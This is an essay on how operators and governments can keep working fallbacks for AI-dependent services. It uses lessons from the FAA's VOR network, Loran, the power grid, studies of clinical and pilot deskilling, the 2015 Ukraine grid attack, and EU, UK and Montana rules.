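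The contiguous United States had 896 VORs when the reduction began. The FAA's *VOR MON Program Status* (2021) set a target of 590 by 2030, and the agency's 2025 presentation for pilots, *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption*, gave the target as 594. By April 2026 the FAA had removed 215, leaving 681.

That month Lawrence (2026), who manages the FAA's navigation programs, announced in *FAA Navigation Programs Update* that the reduction program would close in July for lack of funds. As a result, the agency is redrawing its list of VORs to keep and expects a larger backup network than it had planned, though it may still remove others through its ordinary procedures.

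The FAA promised pilots that an aircraft at least 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres) above the ground should be able to receive a VOR signal almost anywhere in the contiguous states. It also promised that the aircraft should be within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) of an airport where it can land by instruments without GPS or radar, except in places that never had such an airport nearby. In 2025 the FAA listed 194 of these airports.

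It could promise this with fewer beacons because it extended the distance at which pilots may rely on each one. At 5,000 feet, the limit rose from 40 nautical miles to 70. The area a beacon covers grows with the square of the distance:

(70 ÷ 40)² = 3.1

Each beacon covers about three times as much area as before. Pilots did not have to buy or change any equipment to use the longer range.

The VOR network has gaps below 5,000 feet. In *Time To Get A GPS Backup*, an opinion column in Plane & Pilot, the pilot Isabel Goyer calls the network "rudimentary" and expects it to serve low-flying aircraft very poorly. Niles (2026), who works on the VOR program, proposed showing pilots and controllers where the gaps are, so they know before GPS fails. Airliners have a better backup, distance measuring equipment, which calculates a position from the distances to two or more ground stations. The FAA is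 adding about 123 of these stations, mainly to cover the 62 busiest airports, and expects to finish in 2035.

The cost of the VOR network is uncertain. When the FAA listed the first VORs for removal, the magazine Flying reported that replacing the whole network of nearly 1,000 would cost $1 billion, or roughly $1 million each. At that price, replacing 590 would cost about $590 million. This one-time cost excludes yearly spending on power, repairs and inspection flights.

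The FAA has not made the purchase. The network works today, but nobody has funded a plan to maintain it. More than 95 percent of the beacons had outlived their economic service life when Flying reported the figure, and Lawrence now describes most of the equipment as over 30 years old and "becoming unsustainable". The agency found two companies with viable products in 2025, but it has no contract to buy new VORs and cannot afford to develop one. Its options include taking parts from some beacons to repair others.

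### Why the VOR network survived

The adoption problem CISA described hardly arose for VORs, because pilots had bought the receivers when VORs were the main system. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *A Minimum Operational Network (MON) of VORs* describes the reduced network as meant to serve aircraft that already have VOR receivers.

FAA rules also keep much of that equipment in use. Airlines and charter companies must carry a navigation system that does not depend on GPS. Private pilots with basic GPS must carry one too, but those whose receivers use the FAA's satellite corrections don't have to, so some of the small aircraft that the VOR network is meant to protect may be unable to use it.

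Pilots also had an organization, AOPA, to defend the network. According to AOPA's *FAA begins decommissioning VORs*, the FAA first proposed removing about 500 beacons. AOPA argued for a larger network and a slower reduction, and the FAA reduced the planned removals to 308 and raised the number of airports for emergency landings from 145 to 189. AOPA is describing its own success, so it may exaggerate its influence, but the plans changed in the direction it wanted.

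The FAA's procedure for removing VORs slowed the process further. The FAA (2016) adopted its final policy almost five years after it first asked for comments. It studies each beacon separately and invites objections. Some air routes must by law follow VORs, so removing one beacon can mean redrawing several routes, and the FAA was still proposing such changes in 2026. The Coast Guard, by contrast, treated Loran-C as a single system and ended it with about a month's notice.

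The most important difference was probably who paid. The FAA runs the beacons and is responsible for safe flight, so it would have to deal with the consequences of removing too many. The Coast Guard was paying for a system that would mainly have benefited others. The FAA could also close some beacons and keep the rest, because a network of 590 is still useful. A few Loran towers could have supplied time over a large area, but positions in far fewer places.

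A hospital's manual procedures are more likely to keep their funding than Loran was if the department that pays for them is also responsible for patients during an outage. They are less likely to keep it than Loran was if the technology budget pays for the AI, the staff budget pays for the people who could replace it, and each manager has to show savings.

### How the power grid uses GPS without depending on it

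CISA's model of good practice is the power grid, where GPS time improves efficiency but older equipment can keep the power on without it. Because the older equipment runs every day, faults show up at once and staff stay familiar with it, which avoids most of the work of keeping a fallback ready. A water company could use AI in the same way, to suggest pump settings that save electricity while a conventional controller keeps the pressure within safe limits. If the AI failed, the company would pay more for electricity but its customers would still have water.

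However, an operator that keeps the older system as a fallback gives up any saving from removing it. The loss is small when the AI improves on work that other equipment already does, but large for a hospital that bought AI to employ fewer radiologists, because its fallback would be the radiologists it no longer employs.

A new backup can also displace an older one. CISA asked whether phone companies would still buy the clocks that keep their networks running during a GPS outage if the government endorsed an "un-jammable" backup. A hospital that signs a contract with a second AI company might likewise lay off its manual reviewers and lose its protection against mistakes that both models make.

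### How long a backlog lasts

Even a fallback that works perfectly may be too small. Suppose a service receives 900 cases a day and handles them all with AI, but can handle only 300 without it. During a three-day outage, 600 cases a day go unhandled:

3 × (900 − 300) = 1,800 cases waiting

When the AI returns, the service still receives 900 new cases a day, so it can reduce the backlog only with spare capacity. If it has 10 percent to spare, it can clear 90 extra cases a day:

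1,800 ÷ 90 = 20 days

The disruption therefore lasts 23 days, although the AI was down for only three. The general formula is:

days to clear = days of outage × (daily cases − fallback capacity) ÷ daily spare capacity

| Situation | Cases waiting when the AI returns | Days to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,800 | 20 |
| The outage lasts six days | 3,600 | 40 |
| The fallback handles 600 cases a day | 900 | 10 |
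| The service has 20 percent spare capacity | 1,800 | 10 |
| The fallback team keeps working after the AI returns | 1,800 | Under 5 |

If the fallback team is separate from the staff who work with the AI, as in the last row, it would add 300 cases a day to the 90 of spare capacity, so the service could clear 390 a day. Keeping that team on for a few more days is likely to be much cheaper than maintaining twice the spare capacity all year.

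If the AI failed for another three days when half the backlog remained, the backlog would grow to 2,700 cases and take 30 days to clear. A service with little spare capacity can therefore tolerate only rare outages, even if each is short.

The calculation treats all cases as equally urgent. If 200 of the 900 daily cases are urgent, the fallback can handle those first and use its remaining capacity for 100 others. If 400 are urgent, 100 urgent cases will go unhandled every day, and handling them after the outage may be too late. The number of urgent cases is therefore a better guide than the total to how large the fallback should be.

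A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women measured how much staff time AI can replace in breast screening. The trial, described by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. AI support cut the reading workload by 44 percent, and clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with it, compared with 5.0 under the standard method.

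The trial's figures can be used to estimate the effects of an outage, although it did not test one. A clinic that had cut its reading staff by 44 percent would have 56 percent of the staff it needs to have two radiologists read each scan. In a three-day outage, it would fall behind by about 1.3 days' work. With 10 percent spare capacity afterward, it would need 13 days to catch up. Alternatively, it could have one radiologist read each scan, which takes about half the original work. This would avoid a backlog but miss some cancers that a second reader would have found. The clinic should decide beforehand whether its patients can better tolerate delayed readings or single readings.

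### Whether doctors lose skills when they use AI

These calculations assume that the remaining staff can still do the work. With eLoran, staff don't have to practise, because a timing receiver on a phone mast can switch over from GPS by itself. Goyer expects much the same in aircraft, where manufacturers would build eLoran into the navigation equipment and make the change "transparent to the end user". This is a columnist's forecast, but it is plausible because the pilot would still see a position on the same map.

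Pilots need practice to use VORs. The FAA advises them to fly VOR approaches regularly and to avoid loading the approaches into the GPS, because the GPS would then do the work they are trying to practise. A fallback that relies on people's judgement is more like a VOR than eLoran, because people need to practise using it.

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken medical skills comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then performed examinations with or without it, depending on the date.

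The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years in practice.

Zhou points out that the study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. The two groups of patients differed, though having more men in the later group should have raised detection slightly, because men are more likely to have adenomas. More seriously, the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but chance could explain the drop, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change.

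A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

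| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved with AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Individually, six doctors declined, five improved and two stayed about the same.

This is reassuring but does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Their patients were also older and more often had symptoms by then, though the researchers adjusted for this.

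Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors worked without it for months in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a fallback, because it is closer to the first day of an outage. A hospital whose AI has just failed cannot wait months for its doctors' skills to return.

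Other research also suggests that the harm may not last. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls its findings a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may have improved with experience in that time. Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. This seems right, and it is a reason for hospitals to measure how well their own doctors perform without AI.

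New staff may never learn a skill if AI does the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling" and distinguishes it from deskilling, the loss of an ability. An experienced doctor may recover an old skill within weeks, but someone who never had it would need full training. So far, never-skilling is more a concern than a finding. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but the result is tentative because only six doctors took part.

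### What pilots forget

*The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to retain more of these cognitive skills.

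Other studies give less reason for optimism about manual control. *Flying the Needles* describes a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed farther from the correct path than short-haul pilots. The two groups may differ in other ways, but whether pilots flew long-haul or short-haul predicted the results better than any other factor the researchers examined.

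Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, yet believed they had kept a high degree of skill. A hospital or control room therefore should not rely on its staff's own judgement of whether they could manage without the AI.

The aviation studies disagree about how well pilots retain manual control skills, but thinking skills matter more for most AI-dependent services. Ranking patients, judging a loan or deciding how to reroute power is more like working out an aircraft's position without a map than holding it level. NASA training slides, which draw on the Casner study, recommend regular practice in recalling procedures and reasoning through them.

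### Manual operation in Ukraine

Electricity workers in Ukraine had to take over from a control system in 2015. On December 23, attackers who had broken into the computers of three electricity companies remotely opened circuit breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the software in devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers from the control rooms. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the companies restored power within about six hours.

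The attackers had disabled the remote controls, but the breakers still had manual ones, and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. A company that had removed the manual controls or dismissed its field crews would have had to repair its computers before it could restore power.

Two months after the power was restored, US government investigators reported that the companies were still operating under constraints. A fallback plan that assumes a few hours of manual work would not have covered this period, when the companies needed enough people to keep operating.

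The case is a limited guide to AI because the attack disabled conventional control equipment, and closing a breaker is a well-defined task with a visible result. A doctor who takes over from an AI has to make a judgement and may never learn whether it was right.

### What drills preserve

Drills can reveal missing parts of a fallback before an emergency. If a hospital switches off its AI for a shift, staff will find out whether the old software still opens, whether the paper forms match the current procedure, and whether anyone present has the authority to use them. Shelby recommends such drills but gives no results from one, so there is little evidence of their effect on AI fallbacks.

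A full drill also creates a backlog at a busy service. In the example with 900 cases a day, one day without AI would leave 600 cases waiting, and clearing them would take almost a week. Four drills a year would put the service behind for about 27 days.

A cheaper method is to have people handle a small share of the ordinary work without AI every day. If the service sent them 90 of its 900 cases, it would use 30 percent of its manual capacity and create no backlog. Staff could take turns so that everyone practised. The 50 scans a day that a radiologist rereads to check the AI would give radiologists the same practice if the hospital rotated the job.

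In the Polish study, doctors performed colonoscopies without AI throughout the period, and their detection rate still appeared to fall. Regular practice may not be enough on its own if people become less attentive after getting used to the AI's prompts. The service should also record how well its staff perform without AI and retrain them if the results decline.

Daily practice also doesn't test whether staff can handle the volume of cases in an emergency. Staff who handle 90 selected cases on a quiet morning may struggle with 300 during an emergency, when they also have to decide which of the other 600 can wait. They can rehearse that decision only in an occasional full drill, which a service could limit to two hours if it cannot spare a whole day. If the cases arrived evenly over 24 hours, a two-hour drill would leave 50 waiting, fewer than the service can clear in a day.

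## Who has to provide the fallback

An operator pays every year for the spare staff, old equipment and regular practice that a fallback needs, but benefits only when the AI fails. A government can build a shared backup, as Britain is doing with eLoran. It can make operators keep their own, as the FAA does by requiring airlines to carry a navigation system that works without GPS. Or it can let operators decide, as the United States does with phone companies, which buy good clocks to keep their networks running through a GPS outage.

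Governments can also combine these arrangements, as the FAA does by running the VOR beacons and setting rules on what aircraft must carry.

### What Washington asks of GPS users

The Department of Homeland Security wanted users to handle short GPS outages themselves. In 2020 its agency CISA told Congress that the federal government could help but should not be solely responsible. It compared GPS with mains electricity, where hospitals invest heavily in backup power because lives depend on it, while a shop can close until the power returns.

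The hospital is an awkward example because American hospitals don't make this decision entirely on their own. Federal rules require those that treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, to have emergency power and test it. CISA also wrote that no regulation required anyone to adopt a backup for GPS, overlooking the FAA's rule for airlines. Phone companies, which have their own clocks, are better evidence for CISA's advice.

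CISA treated a permanent loss of GPS differently. After a power cut, people can go back to using the same equipment, but if GPS never came back, they would need receivers for a different signal. The agency noted that the government could require critical operators to have a second source without building one itself.

It also described a compromise for a commercial backup built into GPS chips. Only subscribers could use it in normal times, but the government could open it to everyone in an emergency. CISA recommended education, innovation and better planning by operators over a single government-backed system.

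Executive Order 13905, which President Trump signed two months before that report, sounds more demanding. The text, in the Federal Register's *Strengthening National Resilience Through Responsible Use of Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Services* (2020), declares that the government "must ensure critical infrastructure can withstand disruption or manipulation of PNT services". But all its instructions are for federal agencies:

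- The Department of Commerce had a year to write "profiles", which are guides to finding out where a system depends on PNT, detecting interference and managing the risk.
- Homeland Security had a year to plan tests of how infrastructure copes when PNT fails or misleads it.
- Agencies had to turn the profiles into requirements for federal contracts.
- Commerce had 180 days to offer a source of official time that does not depend on navigation satellites.

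The order calls only for "responsible use" of PNT by operators, which means using it so that a disruption does little harm. A company that sells equipment to the government may face requirements in its contract, but a water utility with no federal contracts can ignore the order. CISA nevertheless called it "incumbent on users" to apply the order's principles. Martin still listed the order as national policy in April 2026. With the 2018 timing law unfunded, the United States has no shared civilian backup, and the order does not require operators to arrange their own.

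### What the EU AI Act requires

Rules about AI failures can require a shutdown control that lets a person stop the AI, a second supplier that can take over if the first one fails, or a manual procedure that tells staff how to do the work themselves. Requiring a tested non-AI channel goes further, because the operator has to show that the service can continue without AI. A hospital with only a shutdown control, for example, could have nobody able to do the work once the AI is stopped.

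The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, this includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act allows fully automated operation, but people must be able to oversee it.

The clearest requirement in *Article 14 human oversight* is a shutdown control. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the AI's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". A shutdown control suits a robot inspecting a pipeline better than a hospital's AI for ranking emergency patients, since the patients will still be waiting after the AI halts.

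Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but it makes backup plans optional. Developers "may" achieve this resilience through technical redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. A second copy of the same model would seem to qualify as redundancy, although it would repeat most of the first copy's mistakes. The article doesn't require a second supplier or a way to work without AI.

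These rules do not apply to infrastructure yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to move the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the rules start on August 2, 2028.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Developers therefore have little official detail on how resilient their systems must be.

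The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the term covers AI intended by its developer to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It excludes AI meant solely to improve efficiency, optimize performance or automate work.

A water company's AI that suggests pump settings to save electricity would therefore probably escape the high-risk rules. That is reasonable while a conventional controller keeps the water pressure safe. But if the company later removed the controller, its customers would depend on the AI for their water. The AI might still escape the rules, because the Act classifies AI by the purpose its developer intends, which might not have changed, rather than by what happens when the AI stops.

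### Financial rules in the EU and Britain

Financial regulators come closer to requiring a fallback because they focus on keeping the service running. Shelby contrasts rules about whether AI is trustworthy with rules about whether a service can continue without it. A bank could have accurate, fair and well-documented AI and still be unable to operate without it. Different teams often handle the two sets of rules, so a bank may check its AI for bias without considering what would happen if the supplier closed its account.

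The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and treats AI like any other technology. Firms must have and test an exit plan for outside technology services that support their critical or important functions. The plan has to identify alternatives and allow the firm to move the work to another supplier, or take it in-house, without disrupting its business.

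But DORA allows the replacement to be another AI model and does not require the firm to keep a second supplier connected. An exit plan therefore helps most when the firm has time to carry it out, as the Pentagon did when it spent seven months replacing Claude, and much less if the AI fails without warning.

British financial firms have to name their important services and set a limit on how much disruption each service can tolerate. They must show that they could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible scenario. Firms had to be fully ready during 2025. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the regulators, has said that these rules apply to AI and that it will not write special rules for AI.

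Suppose a payment company decides it can tolerate four hours without checking transfers. If the AI that checks them could plausibly fail for two days, the company needs another way to check them. It can choose human reviewers, fixed rules or a second AI model, so the fallback doesn't have to be non-AI.

A time limit also misses silent failures, such as a credit model that promptly approves the wrong loans. Shelby would have firms also set a limit on wrong answers and switch to the fallback when the AI exceeds it. This would catch silent failures only where firms learn of wrong answers quickly.

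Britain's regime for critical third parties regulates the suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators published their rules for these companies in November 2024. When Shelby wrote in July 2026, commentators expected major AI and cloud companies to be designated.

Supervisors who can see the whole sector may notice that twenty banks rely on one supplier's model, which no single bank can see. They may also be able to make that supplier more reliable. But if the supplier fails anyway, each bank will still need its own way to keep working.

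### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

Montana came close to requiring a fallback for AI in infrastructure. As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control of a critical facility and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Operators would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI, and review the plan every year.

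The legislature removed both duties. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that an amendment replaced the shutdown requirement with a risk management policy. The governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025, according to the Montana Free Press's *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect immediately.

The law now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires a "reasonable" policy that considers a recognized framework for managing AI risk. NIST's framework, one of those it lists, does cover deactivating AI that misbehaves and planning for failures by outside suppliers. But the framework is voluntary, and an operator only has to consider it. (The law also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.)

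The operator doesn't have to write the policy until it starts using the AI. That is late to start thinking about a fallback, because the operator may already have dismissed the people who used to do the work.

The final text passed by the Montana Legislature also covers less. It applies to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but its definitions do not explain what makes a decision consequential. It excludes antifraud software, so it would not cover a payment company's AI for blocking transfers.

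The Act mainly protects computing from government restrictions. A restriction that infringes on people's rights must serve a "compelling government interest." The original bill listed shutting down AI in critical infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the final version replaced that example with requiring a facility to develop a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, but a state agency that later wanted to require manual controls could not cite the shutdown example, which would have been its best argument.

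In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in Australia and other countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The principles include advice on human oversight and on preparing for AI failures, but operators do not have to follow them. Thapa and colleagues find that existing AI and security frameworks give operators limited help with their hardest problems, such as old equipment, services that can never stop and models that a vendor controls.

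The table shows which duties each rule imposes for AI.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Shutdown control | Second supplier | Manual procedure | Tested non-AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Starts in December 2027 for infrastructure | Yes | No | No | No, backups are optional |
| DORA | In force | No | A tested plan for moving to one, or in-house | No | No, another AI may take over |
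| British rules on important services | In force | No | Firm's choice | Firm's choice | No, another AI may take over |
| British regime for critical third parties | In force, for suppliers the Treasury designates | No | No | No | No |
| Montana bill as introduced | Amended before it passed | Yes | No | Yes, a return to human control | Yes |
| Montana law | In force | No | No | No | No |

### Why operators may buy too little protection

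An operator pays the whole cost of a fallback but receives only part of the benefit. The payment company's fallback costs $1 million a year and saves the company $4 million in a two-day outage. Suppose such an outage happens once every eight years, and the fallback also saves shops and customers $6 million each time. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

Benefit to the company: $4 million ÷ 8 = $0.5 million a year

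Benefit to everyone: ($4 million + $6 million) ÷ 8 = $1.25 million a year

The fallback is worth more than it costs, but the company would lose $500,000 a year by keeping it. A rival without a fallback can also undercut the company's prices, and customers will not notice the difference until the AI fails. The Coast Guard faced a similar choice with Loran.

A government could require the fallback, pay the company slightly more than $500,000 a year to keep it, or make the company compensate shops and customers after an outage. Having to pay compensation gives the company a reason to prepare and lets it choose how, but this works poorly for rare disasters, because a company that owes more than it owns will go bankrupt. A subsidy avoids that problem, but officials would need to know the company's costs, and the company would have a reason to exaggerate them.

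### The case against mandates

A mandate can cost more than it saves. If the outage happened once every sixteen years instead of every eight, the same fallback would be worth $625,000 a year to everyone, and a law requiring it would waste $375,000 a year. Lawmakers seldom know how often such outages happen, and a rule for all payment companies would include some that don't need the fallback.

The EU's experience gives this objection some support. When lawmakers amended the AI Act, they acknowledged that the burden of compliance had been "heavier than expected", partly because of the missing standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment gave more time without fixing this. But backups are optional under the Act, so they can explain little of the burden. The episode is better evidence against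 enforcing a rule before anyone has worked out how to comply with it.

Mandates can also keep companies using outdated technology. Suppose Congress had required phone companies to install eLoran receivers in 2008, when eLoran looked like the only affordable backup. By 2020, optical fibre kept much better time than eLoran in government tests, but the companies would still have had to maintain their eLoran receivers. Similarly, the Financial Conduct Authority says it avoids special AI rules because AI changes within months.

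Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by requiring a result rather than a particular technology. A rule that phone networks must keep time to within 1.5 microseconds for 30 days without satellites would let each company choose eLoran, fibre or a better clock. CISA meant this kind of rule when it wrote about an "outcome-oriented framework".

For AI, the rule also has to specify which failure to plan for. If it only required a hospital to treat all urgent patients for three days after losing its AI, the hospital could rely on a second model, which might make the same mistakes. Requiring the hospital to plan for having no machine-learning model available would prevent this, while still letting it choose between people and conventional software. US nuclear regulators similarly tell plants to assume a shared software fault.

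Operators can comply on paper without having a fallback that works, and this is hard to prevent. An inspector can read a risk management policy in an hour, but can check a fallback only by watching a hospital work without its AI. The policy may describe staff who left years ago. A backup generator is easy to test, because the lights either stay on or go out. It may take weeks of results to show whether doctors still perform well without AI. An operator that knows the date of a test can also bring in extra staff for it.

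A mandate without a realistic test could be worse than no mandate, because customers and officials would believe in a fallback that did not exist. Unannounced drills would give better evidence of whether the fallback works, although they would delay some patients' care or some payments.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. With fallbacks, manual procedures may also disappear during the wait.

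Governments could limit that loss with a narrower rule. An operator would have to show that its service could survive losing the AI before closing its last manual process. The FAA does something similar when it studies each VOR and invites objections before removing it. Operators would have to pay for the review, but only those that failed it would have to keep the old process.

The review would need an independent judge, which the Loran closure lacked when Homeland Security certified it in 2009 before finishing its own study.

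A full mandate is easiest to justify for a service that cannot stop safely and whose failure mostly hurts other people, such as a power grid. It is hard to justify for a company that can close for a day and bear most of the loss itself.

### Why a shared backup suits time better than AI

An eLoran tower can give the time to every receiver within range. Another million receivers would not raise its running costs or worsen the service for existing users. The government would also need only one specification. Private companies struggle to charge for an open broadcast, so there is a good argument for the state to provide it.

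Even so, CISA warned that a free government service would compete directly with commercial ones. If the commercial providers closed, the country could end up with a narrower range of services than before.

AI fallbacks have different economics because a reviewer who is checking transfers for one bank cannot check them for another at the same time. Suppose ten banks would each need 100 reviewers if their AI failed. If the failures never overlapped, a national team of 100 could cover all ten banks. But if the banks used the same model and it failed everywhere, they would need 1,000 reviewers at once. A shared team would save the most money on separate failures, which each bank has the most reason to prepare for anyway, but it would be far too small for a simultaneous failure, which most needs public action.

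The reviewers would also have to know each bank's customers, software and rules, and they would be no use to a hospital or a water company.

The closest equivalent to eLoran would be a public AI model, or computing capacity the government reserved for essential services. Either could help if a supplier went offline or withdrew its model, much like the emergency signal CISA described. But a public model might share the commercial model's mistakes. If operators got rid of their staff and their fixed rules because they trusted the public model, the government would have created another single point of failure.

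Governments can help more by sharing the parts of a fallback that are easy to copy. Banks could all use the same list of known fraudulent accounts, and hospitals could use the same training courses and test cases with known answers. Each operator would still have to employ staff who could use them.
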